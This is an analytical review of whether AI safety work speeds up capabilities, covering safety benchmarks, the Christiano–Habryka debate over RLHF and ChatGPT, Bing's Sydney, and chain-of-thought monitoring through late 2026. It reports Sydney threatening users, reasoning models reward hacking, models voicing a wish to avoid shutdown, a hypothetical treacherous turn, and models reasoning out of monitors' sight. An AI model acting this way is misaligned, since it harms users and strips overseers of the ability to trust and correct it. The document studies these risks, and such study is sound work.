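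Ren and colleagues classify QuALITY and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as benchmarks for scalable oversight, which is research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. They find that both benchmarks largely measure capability. But oversight researchers chose these questions for their difficulty. A debate experiment, for instance, tests how much the debate helps a weaker judge find the right answer, and a stronger model's unaided score does not measure that. Ren and colleagues reply that many oversight methods amount to ways of getting better answers. That may be true, but the correlations between benchmark scores and capability are not evidence for it.

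Commenting on the paper's online summary, nostalgebraist asked why it discussed "slope" as well as correlation. In an ordinary straight-line fit, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the spread of the benchmark scores and divided by the spread of the capabilities scores, so once the correlation is known, the slope adds only information about spread. Spread is important because if the best and worst models score 71% and 70% on a safety benchmark, nobody will advertise the difference, however closely it follows capability. Spearman correlation uses only the order of the models, so it cannot distinguish this benchmark from one on which scores run from 20% to 90%. Nostalgebraist suggested reporting the spread directly or using the slope alone. In a personal reply, adamk agreed that spread was the more natural way to describe the issue and said the team had focused on correlation to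 have one standard measure for every benchmark.

Another commenter, shash42, objected that the correlations describe the models companies happened to build. Newer models tend to be more capable and may also have had more safety training, which would produce a correlation even if neither caused the other. If developers began removing knowledge of weapons from their best models, the correlation for WMDP could turn positive. Someone could also manipulate the result by choosing which models to include. adamk accepted that the correlations are not causal and depend on the choice of models, but defended them as a starting point for predicting which problems will persist.

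In the same reply, adamk hoped that researchers would find training methods that make every safety property improve along with capability. If they succeeded, all safety benchmarks would correlate highly with capability. A high correlation can therefore mean that a benchmark never measured safety, or that safety researchers solved the problem and every leading developer adopted the solution.

### Later studies

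The highest-scoring model in the main 2024 analysis is far behind the models of 2026. The sample was also less varied than its size suggests, because eight of the 26 chat models were different sizes of Qwen-1.5. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of models can matter. It tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on safety benchmarks for AI agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether they were unsafe. The share of harmless records that models recognised as harmless had an 85% correlation with MMLU scores across the first nine models, but only 16% across 20. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −64% across seven models, disappeared when the sample grew to 18.

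Whether R-Judge looks like a capability test also depends on which kind of mistake the score counts. For the same 20 models and the same R-Judge answers, the correlation with MMLU rose from 16% to 71% when the score gave equal weight to harmless and unsafe records.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) checks for hidden common causes. It tested ten models in ten languages and compared MMLU accuracy with two safety measures. Across the 100 model-language pairs, accuracy had a correlation of −47% with the success rate of attacks and 84% with a measure of cultural sensitivity. The paper then subtracted each model's average and each language's average to see whether a model did better on safety in the languages where it was unusually accurate. The correlations shrank to −3% and 23%. Most of the original pattern therefore came from differences between models and between languages, which could have many causes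 besides capability.

*PropensityBench* (2025) supports the 2024 finding that safety benchmarks vary widely in their relation to capability. It reports only a weak correlation between models' inclination towards unsafe behaviour and their ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The paper uses these ratings, which are based on users' votes, to measure general capability, whereas Ren and colleagues had listed them as an alignment benchmark.

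*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that benchmarks claiming to measure the same capability tend to rank models in a similar order, but those claiming to measure the same safety property do not. The authors caution that the safety tests are not necessarily badly made, since a property such as fairness may have several independent parts. But there is then no agreed safety measure to use as the numerator of the safety-capabilities ratio, and a method that passes the test with one safety benchmark may fail it with another that claims to measure the same property.

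## The dispute over RLHF after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within about two months it had 100 million monthly users. The main question about RLHF then became how much money a model's release draws into AI, which comparing the model before and after training cannot show. In January 2023 Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, disagreed in the comments. Over several rounds of replies, the two quantified their disagreement. Their numbers are rough guesses, but they show which assumptions matter most.

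### Christiano's defence

Christiano gave several reasons to think that RLHF had sped up AI only slightly. One was that companies could largely do without it, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and cruder techniques could fix many of the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more for revenue over time, but as it did, somebody else would also become more certain to develop it.

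Christiano also argued that safety researchers' accidental contribution to capabilities should be a small part of the total, because they are a small fraction of the people working on AI, they are not trying to speed it up, and each extra person working at the same time adds less than the last. He allowed that the details of a particular case could overturn this presumption, but he thought that most critics of RLHF had not looked at the details realistically.

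Christiano also argued that holding RLHF back would create an overhang, because people would underestimate language models for longer and progress would jump once they discovered their mistake. Lower spending now would also leave more room for a sudden increase later, so he preferred a world in which training a transformative AI costs $10 billion to one in which it costs $1 billion. He expected most useful safety work to happen once researchers had nearly dangerous systems to study, which makes early delay less valuable. He thought these effects together would cancel most of the benefit of slowing down. He compared keeping AI bad at doing what people want to opposing improvements to the tax code so that the public will resent taxes more.

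If imitation was nearly as good and others would have developed RLHF anyway, the benefit of Christiano's work to safety is less clear. One commenter concluded that the work must have been neutral at best. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that by the commenter's reasoning scaling up language models would be neutral too. He thought the head start let researchers build on RLHF with ideas such as debate and learn how to turn alignment theory into working systems. He also thought it made it easier to argue for work on harder problems, because few people will worry about the flaws of a basic solution that nobody has tried.

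### What made ChatGPT succeed

Habryka thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He also doubted that anyone else had been about to do the same. He counted a year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT (the real gap was about two and a half years), and in that time the only other laboratory to build its own RLHF system was Anthropic, many of whose staff had come from OpenAI.

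Habryka recalled Christiano's earlier argument that if RLHF removed an obstacle to selling AI, people focused on capabilities would already be working on it. He thought ChatGPT had shown this to be wrong, because the obstacle was real and the people who removed it had been working on safety.

Christiano attributed ChatGPT's impact mainly to changes other than RLHF. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to the public and made it very easy to try, whereas it had offered earlier models mainly to software developers. The underlying model had also improved since GPT-3, and few people had noticed until ChatGPT went viral. He thought a version trained only to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect. He also thought the public would have found out how good language models had become anyway, probably by the time GPT-4 came out.

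Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT. Christiano said that Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, and would have done RLHF or something equally good without any earlier safety work. Habryka replied that Schulman was motivated by safety and might have stayed away if someone had persuaded him that RLHF was removing a commercial obstacle. If a team with no ties to Christiano's circle had arrived at RLHF, that would have been better evidence that the method was inevitable.

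Jan Leike, who had taken over Christiano's team, later gave an account that partly supports each side. He said ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than its predecessors, and that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. But he also said OpenAI had made it easier to access and better aligned with what people wanted to do with it. A news article republished by the University of Nebraska Medical Center credits RLHF more than any other advance with turning chatbots into mainstream technology. That view was common, but it doesn't compare RLHF with the alternative Christiano had in mind, a chatbot trained by imitation and released in the same way.

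### From $10 billion to weeks

Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside firms such as Google. $10 billion is 2% to 5% of that total. Christiano had found the figure unreasonable, but once he saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he said he could probably accept it.

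If progress were proportional to spending, 2% to 5% more money for one year would produce an extra 2% to 5% of a year's progress, or about 1 to 2.5 weeks. Extra money usually produces less than that, partly because skilled researchers are scarce. Christiano estimated that a one-year increase would speed up progress by less than a week, and a more general increase by one to two weeks. Overall, he estimated that very powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later without the ChatGPT release.

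Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money that followed ChatGPT was more dangerous than average because more of it would go directly towards AGI, meaning AI that can do most things people can. He guessed that each of these dollars sped up AGI three to five times as much as an ordinary dollar of AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's range by three to five gives 3 to 20 weeks, so this difference alone could explain the gap between their estimates. Habryka also expected the extra spending to lead to more spending in later years, and thought ChatGPT might have made the race between companies much worse.

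One commenter thought the investment total was too high. If four large companies each spent $50 billion, with two dollars going to equipment for every dollar of salary and an average salary of $300,000, each would employ about 55,000 people on AI. The commenter guessed that the large companies would instead spend about $50 billion between them. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for new companies gives a total of $150 billion, of which $10 billion is about 7%. If the $10 billion is right, a smaller total makes ChatGPT more important. Habryka later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, after the bank UBS reported that no consumer application had ever grown faster.

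All these figures are for ChatGPT's release, and RLHF deserves only part of the credit. Habryka gave it at least half, which implies at least four to eight weeks. If Christiano is right that imitation would have done almost as well, RLHF's share is close to zero.

Long after publishing his defence, Christiano added a guess that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. They cover only his own contribution, and other people's work on RLHF would add to the effect.

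The required safety benefit depends heavily on which of these estimates is used. At the first section's hypothetical risk of 0.1 percentage points per month, the benefit would have to be just over 0.01 points to offset four days of acceleration, and about 0.1 to 0.2 points to offset four to eight weeks.

Christiano doubted that early weeks were worth that much. If the public had started paying attention to AI a week sooner, and everything afterwards had also happened a week sooner, the world would have lost a week of the period before that attention. Few people were working to reduce the risk in 2018, so he thought the loss was small and that earlier attention might even have been good. Habryka worried more that Google and Microsoft had joined the race, because he regarded them as less careful than the leading AI laboratories and thought their commitment to AI would make regulation harder.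 Another commenter thought large companies might welcome rules that burdened smaller rivals, and that a series of startling products could increase public support for regulation.

### Whether there is room for a $10 billion effect

Before accepting the figure, Christiano had objected that Habryka gave ChatGPT too much credit. AI investment in 2023 also depended on OpenAI's existence, decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the surprising success of the transformer. Christiano argued that if every such cause received as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, together they would explain far more than 100% of the variation in investment.

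Habryka replied with an estimate that AI investment varied by about 50% from year to year, depending on market conditions and on which products took off, and that products accounted for half of this variation. That made between $50 billion and $125 billion attributable to products. $10 billion is between 8% and 20% of that amount, which he considered a reasonable share for the most successful AI product of the period.

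Christiano then pointed out that the rule he had invoked was less strict than it sounded. Variances have to add up to the total, but effects do not. The variance is the square of the standard deviation σ, which measures the typical size of the swings, and for independent causes:

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …

Suppose investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion. One hundred independent causes that each typically move it by $10 billion would together produce that standard deviation, because 100 × 10² = 100². Their effects would add up to $1,000 billion if they all went in the same direction, but independent effects partly cancel out. Each cause explains only 1% of the variance. If Habryka's range of $50 billion to $125 billion is treated as a range for the standard deviation, a $10 billion effect explains 0.6% to 4% of the variance, much less than the 8% to 20% he had been defending. He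 agreed that he had been thinking about the math slightly wrong.

The correction removes the objection to a $10 billion effect, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT had an effect that large. It also assumes that the causes were independent, and many of those on Christiano's list depended on each other. Without OpenAI there would have been no ChatGPT, so OpenAI and ChatGPT can each be fully responsible for the same $10 billion. The same may be true of RLHF and the free chat website, if ChatGPT needed both to succeed. In that case there is no single correct way to divide the credit, and it is more useful to ask what would have happened if RLHF had arrived later.

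Christiano suggested asking how much investment ChatGPT brought forward, and by how long. If ChatGPT added $10 billion a year in investment, and GPT-4 would otherwise have had the same effect on its release three and a half months later, in March 2023, then ChatGPT added only about $3 billion in total. But this argument addresses only the timing of one release. OpenAI also trained GPT-4 with RLHF, so GPT-4 would also have been different without it.

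Christiano saw a lasting difference of outlook behind the dispute. He described Habryka as more inclined to see events as contingent and random, while Christiano expected underlying conditions, such as better models and cheaper computing, to produce roughly the same outcome whoever acted first. ChatGPT's later growth does not settle the disagreement, because both views are compatible with a boom that began in late 2022.

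### Two OpenAI models compared

Part of the dispute was whether imitation was nearly as good as RLHF. Christiano cited two of OpenAI's models for developers, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI had trained the first by supervised fine-tuning and the second with reinforcement learning against a reward model. He had seen direct comparisons that suggested the second was a real but modest improvement.

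The comparison has two weaknesses. OpenAI may have trained the two models on different data, so reinforcement learning may not be the only difference between them. OpenAI also trained text-davinci-002 on the model outputs that people had rated highest, which goes beyond plain imitation and which some people count as a form of RLHF. Comparing the two models can therefore show roughly what reinforcement learning adds once a company has human ratings, but not what a company could do without those ratings.

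In the InstructGPT experiments, which were better controlled, the RLHF model beat the imitation model in about 73% of comparisons. That gap isn't trivial, but it doesn't show whether the weaker model would have failed as a product.

Average quality may also be the wrong comparison. One commenter suggested that RLHF does more to prevent bad answers than to improve good ones, and that companies decide whether to release a model largely by how well they can prevent misbehavior. If so, two models could score about the same on ordinary requests while only one was fit for public release.

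### Bing's "Sydney"

Microsoft seemed to provide a test of this in February 2023, when it added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. In long conversations the chatbot called itself Sydney, an internal codename. It argued with users, threatened some, and tried to persuade a *New York Times* columnist to leave his wife.

In a comment on *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a LessWrong post about these conversations, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen proposed that Sydney was an early GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on sample dialogues, without RLHF. A model trained by imitation learns how to reply in conversations like its examples. If a conversation drifts away from those examples, the model may give a strange reply, which becomes part of the text it continues from and makes another strange reply more likely. RLHF trains a model on its own answers and penalises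 the bad ones, so it can learn to return to normal after a strange reply.

Habryka took this as evidence for his side. Microsoft had apparently used the next best method for several months, and he called the result "economically unviable". He predicted that the company would need RLHF to fix it.

Later information mostly supports Branwen's account of the training. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that the chatbot ran on GPT-4, and *The new Bing* (2023) dates Microsoft's first tests of the model to late summer 2022. OpenAI then spent about six months fine-tuning GPT-4 with human feedback before its own release. OpenAI also warned Microsoft against putting GPT-4 into Bing without further training, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. On 1 March 2023 Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft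 executive working on Bing, said that its new choice of chat styles involved models with different fine-tuning and RLHF, among other changes. Sydney therefore probably had little or no RLHF at launch, although none of this is a published account of its training.

Habryka's conclusion is weaker than Branwen's, because RLHF was not the only difference between Sydney and ChatGPT. Sydney had a newer underlying model and could search the web, where it found people's posts about its own behaviour. Its fine-tuning may also have been poor. One commenter noted that Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA, both trained without reinforcement learning, did not. This suggests a more careful company could have done much better without RLHF.

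Microsoft's testing may have been inadequate too. HKCERT's *Microsoft launched Bing chatbot despite OpenAI warning it wasn't ready* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had held back the launch to build a "safety harness". But Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's engineering work on responsible AI, said in CTech's *Bird's eye view* that nobody had fully tested the system until it reached users.

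The phrase "economically unviable" also proved too strong. Microsoft kept the chatbot running, at first by limiting conversations to five exchanges and changing its instructions, and later raised the limit to 30. Parakhin's remark fits Habryka's prediction that the repair would involve RLHF, but Microsoft made so many changes at once that nobody outside the company can tell how much RLHF contributed. Sydney is good evidence that hasty fine-tuning can embarrass a company, but much weaker evidence about the best alternative to RLHF.

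### The charge that RLHF hides problems

Some critics objected that RLHF can leave in place harmful behaviour that looks fine to raters, as with the simulated robot that only appeared to grasp an object. A company might then see a model that seems well behaved and lose interest in deeper fixes. This objection has little to do with whether RLHF speeds up AI.

Christiano replied that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF. They can also train a model with weak raters and have stronger ones check the results, which produces realistic examples of a model misleading the people who judge it. He thought that without RLHF, companies would cover up the same symptoms with cruder methods, and that it was too optimistic to expect superficial failures to force them to find deep solutions. Microsoft's first response to Sydney supports this view, since it shortened conversations without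 changing the model.

Critics also argued that RLHF makes models more dangerous than imitation does. They cited a loss of variety in the answers of text-davinci-002, but OpenAI had not trained that model with reinforcement learning. They also cited research at Anthropic in which models with more RLHF more often expressed a wish to avoid being shut down. Another commenter pointed out that the same research found nearly the same behaviour in large models without RLHF. Christiano suspected that the difference in danger between equally useful models was small and said that only experiments could settle the question.

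The research that RLHF makes possible can also have capability externalities. Christiano wanted researchers to create small examples of a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it can overpower its overseers. A commenter imagined researchers training an agent in a world that contains the source of its reward. They penalise any obvious attempt to tamper with that source, then reward the agent for exploring, so that it gains understanding without seeming to plan anything and eventually seizes the reward. The experiment would demonstrate the danger, but it may also show other developers that rewarding exploration makes agents more capable. Christiano thought researchers could produce the behaviour without new capabilities, by giving a weak system the right motive.

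He did accept that critics would have a powerful objection if training AI on human judgements can never work for very capable systems, because most of the benefits he claimed for RLHF would then disappear. One serious failure would be a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. He thought existing arguments could make this seem about 50% likely, but not 90%. Someone who considers it 90% likely will think RLHF does much less for safety, even if they accept his estimate of a few days' acceleration.

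### Substitutes and later verdicts

Experiments after the exchange gave some support to Christiano's claim about imitation. In 2023 researchers at Meta and several universities fine-tuned a model called LIMA on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. People rated its answers equal to or better than text-davinci-003's 65% of the time, but equal to or better than GPT-4's only 43% of the time. The models differed in their pretraining, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the two methods, but it shows that careful imitation could compete with the kind of RLHF model OpenAI was selling when it launched ChatGPT.

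Direct preference optimisation, another substitute for RLHF, kept the human comparisons but dropped the reinforcement learning and the separate reward model. Researchers at Stanford introduced it in May 2023. It takes the formula that RLHF uses to predict which answer a person will prefer and replaces each answer's score with a measure of how much more likely training has made that answer, so developers can train the language model directly on people's choices. Meta used the method for its Llama 3 models in 2024, after finding that it needed less computing power than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and performed better.

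So a cheaper method matched RLHF in at least one major project, and it appeared within six months of ChatGPT. This supports Christiano's view that the field would not have stayed stuck for long. But its inventors derived it from the mathematics of RLHF, and it still needs people to compare answers, so its quick arrival is poor evidence of what would have happened if nobody had developed RLHF.

Christiano continued to defend his work but conceded that safety researchers might have done better to wait. He had expected more advanced methods, such as debate, to start producing interesting results with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, but he was wrong by a factor of about 100. Most of the follow-up research did not work well on GPT-3 either, so safety researchers could have left RLHF to the companies and spent those years on ideas that worked with smaller models. He found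 this the most convincing argument against the value of his work, and it holds even if RLHF did not speed up AI.

He also thought that critics who wanted to show harm had a stronger case against safety-minded researchers helping to train large language models in the first place than against RLHF.

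## Chain of thought and language-model agents, 2020 to 2026

The safety and capability gains from chain of thought are much harder to debate separately than those from RLHF, because both come from the same text. Hendrycks and Mazeika's stricter standard, which requires safety work to leave general capabilities unchanged, would rule out almost any method that made models reason more in writing, however much it helped the people overseeing them.

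### Why writing out steps helps

Suppose a model has to multiply 47 by 36. To answer at once, it has to write 1,692 from left to right, although each digit depends on carrying from the digits to its right. If it first writes that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, it only has to add two numbers it has already written.

The difficulty comes from the transformer's design. A transformer passes text through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use results only from the layers below it. At the top, the model produces the next word or piece of a word and starts again from the bottom. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the written text is the only way to carry a result from the top back to the bottom. Any long enough sequence of steps, each depending on the one before, therefore has to pass through the text.

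William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out part of this mathematically, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute*. They proved that a transformer that must answer immediately can't solve problems outside a certain class, and mathematicians think that even solving linear equations falls outside it. They later showed that written steps begin to help only when their number grows in proportion to the size of the problem, as in school addition, where 20-digit numbers take twice as many steps as 10-digit ones. These proofs concern what a transformer could do with ideal settings, and a real model may never learn the solution.

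Gwern Branwen's *NN Inner Monologue* gives another, simpler explanation. If a problem takes *n* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *P*, it gets the whole problem right with probability *Pⁿ*. With five steps, a 90% success rate per step gives 59% overall, while 99% gives 95%. Writing the steps down turns one hard problem into several easier ones and so raises *P*. This helps small models much less, because they make too many mistakes even on the easy steps.

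### From readable reasoning to "Let's think step by step"

Some safety researchers wanted AI to reason in readable steps well before language models could do it. In the footnotes to *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Christiano cites his early 2015 post describing something close to today's language-model agents. He also cites a 2016 discussion in which models trained on human feedback solve harder problems by thinking in steps and splitting tasks. His later proposal of iterated amplification developed the same idea. The non-profit research organisation Ought studied a version called factored cognition, in which people try to answer a hard question by splitting it into small pieces that others can work on without seeing the whole. If this works, an overseer can check each piece without being able to solve the full problem.

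The discovery that GPT-3 could reason this way came largely from hobbyists. Branwen dates it to July 2020 and credits early users of GPT-3 and players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on the model. GPT-3 failed most simple multiplication problems, but the players found that it could often solve them if they set up a fictional conversation in which a character worked through the problem step by step.

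A LessWrong post from the same period, *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, connected the trick to the safety research. Its author used AI Dungeon to get GPT-3 to explain how to add up a list of numbers recursively and then carry out the steps. One copy of the model picked out the first number on the list while another kept a running total. The author almost gave up several times while looking for prompts that worked, and GPT-3 still struggled with large sums. One commenter warned that the most impressive demonstrations would tend to be the ones where it was hardest to tell how much of the work the human was doing.

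In a 2021 paper on prompting GPT-3, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell suggested starting the model's answer with the sentence "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." In January 2022 a Google team led by Jason Wei named the technique chain-of-thought prompting and measured its effect systematically. They showed models a few solved problems with the reasoning written out, then tested them on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, rose from about 18% to 58%.

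A few months later, a group led by Takeshi Kojima at the University of Tokyo found that models did not need the solved examples. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems. The group also tried Reynolds and McDonell's 2021 sentence on MultiArith and got 72.2%, which was most of the same gain.

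### Whether anyone brought it forward

In July 2023 Christiano used this history to argue that techniques like chain of thought depend little on who publishes them. He said chain of thought had appeared independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and that people at OpenAI had discussed it before training the model. Branwen's account fits this. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside users in June 2020, a month before the AI Dungeon discovery, and several groups later rediscovered the technique, including the open research collective EleutherAI and academics who called it a "scratchpad".

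Independent discovery does not show that the technique would have spread at the same speed regardless of what anyone did. Matuschak notes in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the best-known paper on the technique came out 19 months after the GPT-3 paper. Throughout that time, a publicly available model was much more capable than most people realised. Someone with a large audience could perhaps have made this widely known sooner.

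Christiano attributed the delay to few people having access to GPT-3 and to the technique not yet working very well. The second reason is consistent with how strongly chain of thought depends on model size. Branwen puts the threshold at more than 80 billion parameters, and in 2020 hardly anyone outside a few companies could run a model that large. Early promotion might therefore have brought widespread use forward by some months, at most 19 and probably far fewer.

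Another reason the discovery is a weak example of a capability externality is that the people who found and measured the technique were mostly players, hobbyists and ordinary machine-learning researchers. Safety researchers had described the general idea years earlier, but there is little sign that the AI Dungeon players needed their help. In 2023, safety researchers still had to decide whether to help improve the agents that people were building with the technique.

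### Christiano's case for readable agents

A language-model agent is a program that has a model plan, use tools and act over many steps. AutoGPT, released in March 2023, was an early and popular example. A user gave it a goal, and the program repeatedly asked the model what to do next and carried out the answer. Better prompts and agent programs can make an existing model more useful without new training, and useful agents give companies a reason to invest more in AI. Some people worried about AI takeover therefore thought safety researchers should not publish what they learned about making agents work. Christiano complained that opponents of sharing this information had mostly not set out their arguments.

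Christiano was mainly defending the publication of test results, but he also argued that progress on agents might be harmless or even good. He thought that, at any given level of ability, an agent built from readable steps is safer than a larger model that reasons internally. The agent chooses each step roughly as a person would judge it, so it tends to avoid sub-plans that people would find unacceptable. Overseers can also inspect the steps and intervene at many points. And if agents work well, developers can reach a given level of ability with a weaker underlying model, which he considered less likely to deceive the people training it.

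He also repeated the overhang argument he had made for RLHF. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models and, he supposed, perhaps only millions on agents. Making some of the cheap improvements to agents early would slow progress later, when he thought time would be more valuable.

This can be written as a small calculation. Suppose that better agents speed up AI by one day now, that *c* days come back later as slower progress, and that each later day is worth *v* times as much as a day now:

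net benefit in present days = *c* × *v* − 1

Christiano guessed that *c* was 0.5 and *v* was 2, which gives a net effect of zero. He was sympathetic to values of *c* from 0 to 0.9, so with *v* still at 2 the result ranges from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days. He described himself as ambivalent, which fits these estimates.

The overhang argument also holds only for a limited time. In a footnote, Christiano observes that *c* must average zero over all forms of progress, because speeding up everything by one day brings powerful AI exactly one day closer. *c* can be well above zero only in neglected areas, where later investment would otherwise pick up the easy gains. Agents were arguably neglected in 2023 but no longer are, so the argument no longer justifies safety researchers' work to improve them.

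Even in 2023, Christiano strongly discouraged anyone from speeding up agents as a way of improving safety. Capabilities researchers would look for the same improvements anyway, so safety researchers would gain little from the effort.

### Habryka's objection

Habryka, who had also challenged Christiano over RLHF, replied in the comments. He thought that sharing information about what models could do was still good overall, but he rejected the claim that progress on agents was good for safety, because he doubted that agents would remain collections of readable steps. He expected the fastest route to be end-to-end training, in which developers put a model in complicated environments and reward it for succeeding, however it does so. He thought the result would be hard to audit and ranked this approach "among the worst ways AI could develop" for alignment.

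Habryka also questioned whether splitting up tasks helped at all. He said that AutoGPT did not really work, and that he knew of no natural task on which a model did better by handing pieces to sub-processes than by following one good prompt. Another commenter offered a counterexample, Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft by writing its own code. Its developers had removed its components one at a time and found that they mattered. Habryka agreed that this was a good example, but he still suspected that a company like OpenAI would get better results from a lot of reinforcement learning and a little surrounding software.

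The disagreement produced some testable predictions. Habryka expected that as models improved, they would do more of their reasoning internally and their chains of thought would become less faithful to their real reasoning. Christiano offered to bet that the gaps between a model's snap judgements, its performance with chain of thought and its performance with tools would grow. He guessed that end-to-end training would improve models' capabilities only marginally, probably less than RLHF had.

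### Reasoning models

OpenAI was already getting results that bore on the question around the time of Christiano's post. Jakub Pachocki, now the company's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that in mid-2023 a project called RLSlow gave his team confidence that they could scale up the training of reasoning models, which learn to form their own chains of thought. He and a colleague then spent a night at the office trying to take in that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves.

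Developers train a reasoning model by giving it problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes a long chain of thought and then an answer. If the answer is right, training makes the whole chain more likely. In the simplest version, nobody grades the reasoning, so the model can learn any way of thinking that leads to correct answers.

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. On the AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method along with its model R1. After pretraining, an experimental version called R1-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning alone, which raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 71.0%. By May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model had solved a famous open problem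 in mathematics in a single attempt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026).

Habryka was right about the route, and Christiano's guess that end-to-end training would add little was badly wrong. Christiano was more accurate about the gap between snap answers and written reasoning, which reasoning models made much wider. His hope that agents might become as useful as people before showing any serious reward hacking (earning reward in ways the developers did not intend) failed. By 2025 researchers had caught reasoning models exploiting flaws in how they were scored.

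These events also show a weakness in a rule that some people took from Christiano's post. A later comment on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* says that methods for training base models are bad to share, but that prompting, agent software and fine-tuning methods that draw more ability out of a model are acceptable if they do so without more "spooky black-box cognition". The training behind o1 happens after pretraining and makes the model think in text, so the rule would seem to allow it. Yet it produced one of the largest jumps in capability of recent years. Anyone who defends sharing such a method on safety grounds relies on the text remaining a good guide to what the model is doing.

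### The case for protecting readable reasoning

For the first two years or so, the chain of thought was a better guide to a model's reasoning than Habryka's objection suggests. Korbak and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and many other organisations, explained why in July 2025. When developers reward only the final answer, training puts little pressure on the chain of thought to look good. It can therefore contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat. Models that exploited a flawed test often wrote phrases like "Let's hack" beforehand. Models also tend to use words in the chain of thought with their usual meanings, because they learn from human writing during pretraining.

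The group gave two reasons why reading the text might catch misbehaviour. A model may have to write its reasoning down because it can't do the task otherwise, or it may just tend to do so. The tendency could disappear if, for example, a model realised someone was watching. Necessity is more dependable, and it ties the oversight gain to the capability gain, because overseers learn most from the text on problems the model could not solve without it. If writing the steps made no difference to performance, the model could write something harmless and do its real reasoning elsewhere.

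The paper also raises a concern about the training method Christiano considered safe. In the 2023 comments, he had favoured rewarding a model for steps that people approve of instead of for results. Korbak and colleagues warn that training the steps directly may teach a model to write reasoning that looks good without reflecting how it reaches decisions. The method might also make models reason more safely, so they want developers to weigh that possible gain in alignment against the loss of visibility into models' reasoning.

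Direct training of the steps is one of four ways they thought readability could be lost. Another is more reinforcement learning, which might let the text drift from ordinary English. DeepSeek had already seen this on a small scale when R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning. For R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. A third is indirect pressure. The same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to please people may change the reasoning too. Finally, developers could adopt a new design that lets a model do long reasoning internally.

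The group asked developers to measure how easily they can monitor their models, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If a model's reasoning became harder to read during training, for instance, a company might choose to use an earlier version. The group also acknowledged that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, and that harmless-looking text is not strong evidence that a model is safe.

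### How readable the reasoning is in late 2026

In early 2026, the signs for chain-of-thought monitoring were still fairly good. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published that March, found that leading models were poor at controlling their reasoning text when asked to. A model that can't control this text will have trouble hiding a plan in it.

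The outlook worsened in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reported that safety researchers said the model appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text. Pachocki, who had helped write the 2025 paper, warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. OpenAI did follow one of the paper's recommendations. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter of more than 25 pages on monitorability, including an outside evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

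On 2 December, AISI published broader results in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 gives some of the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing any working, including ones that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes.

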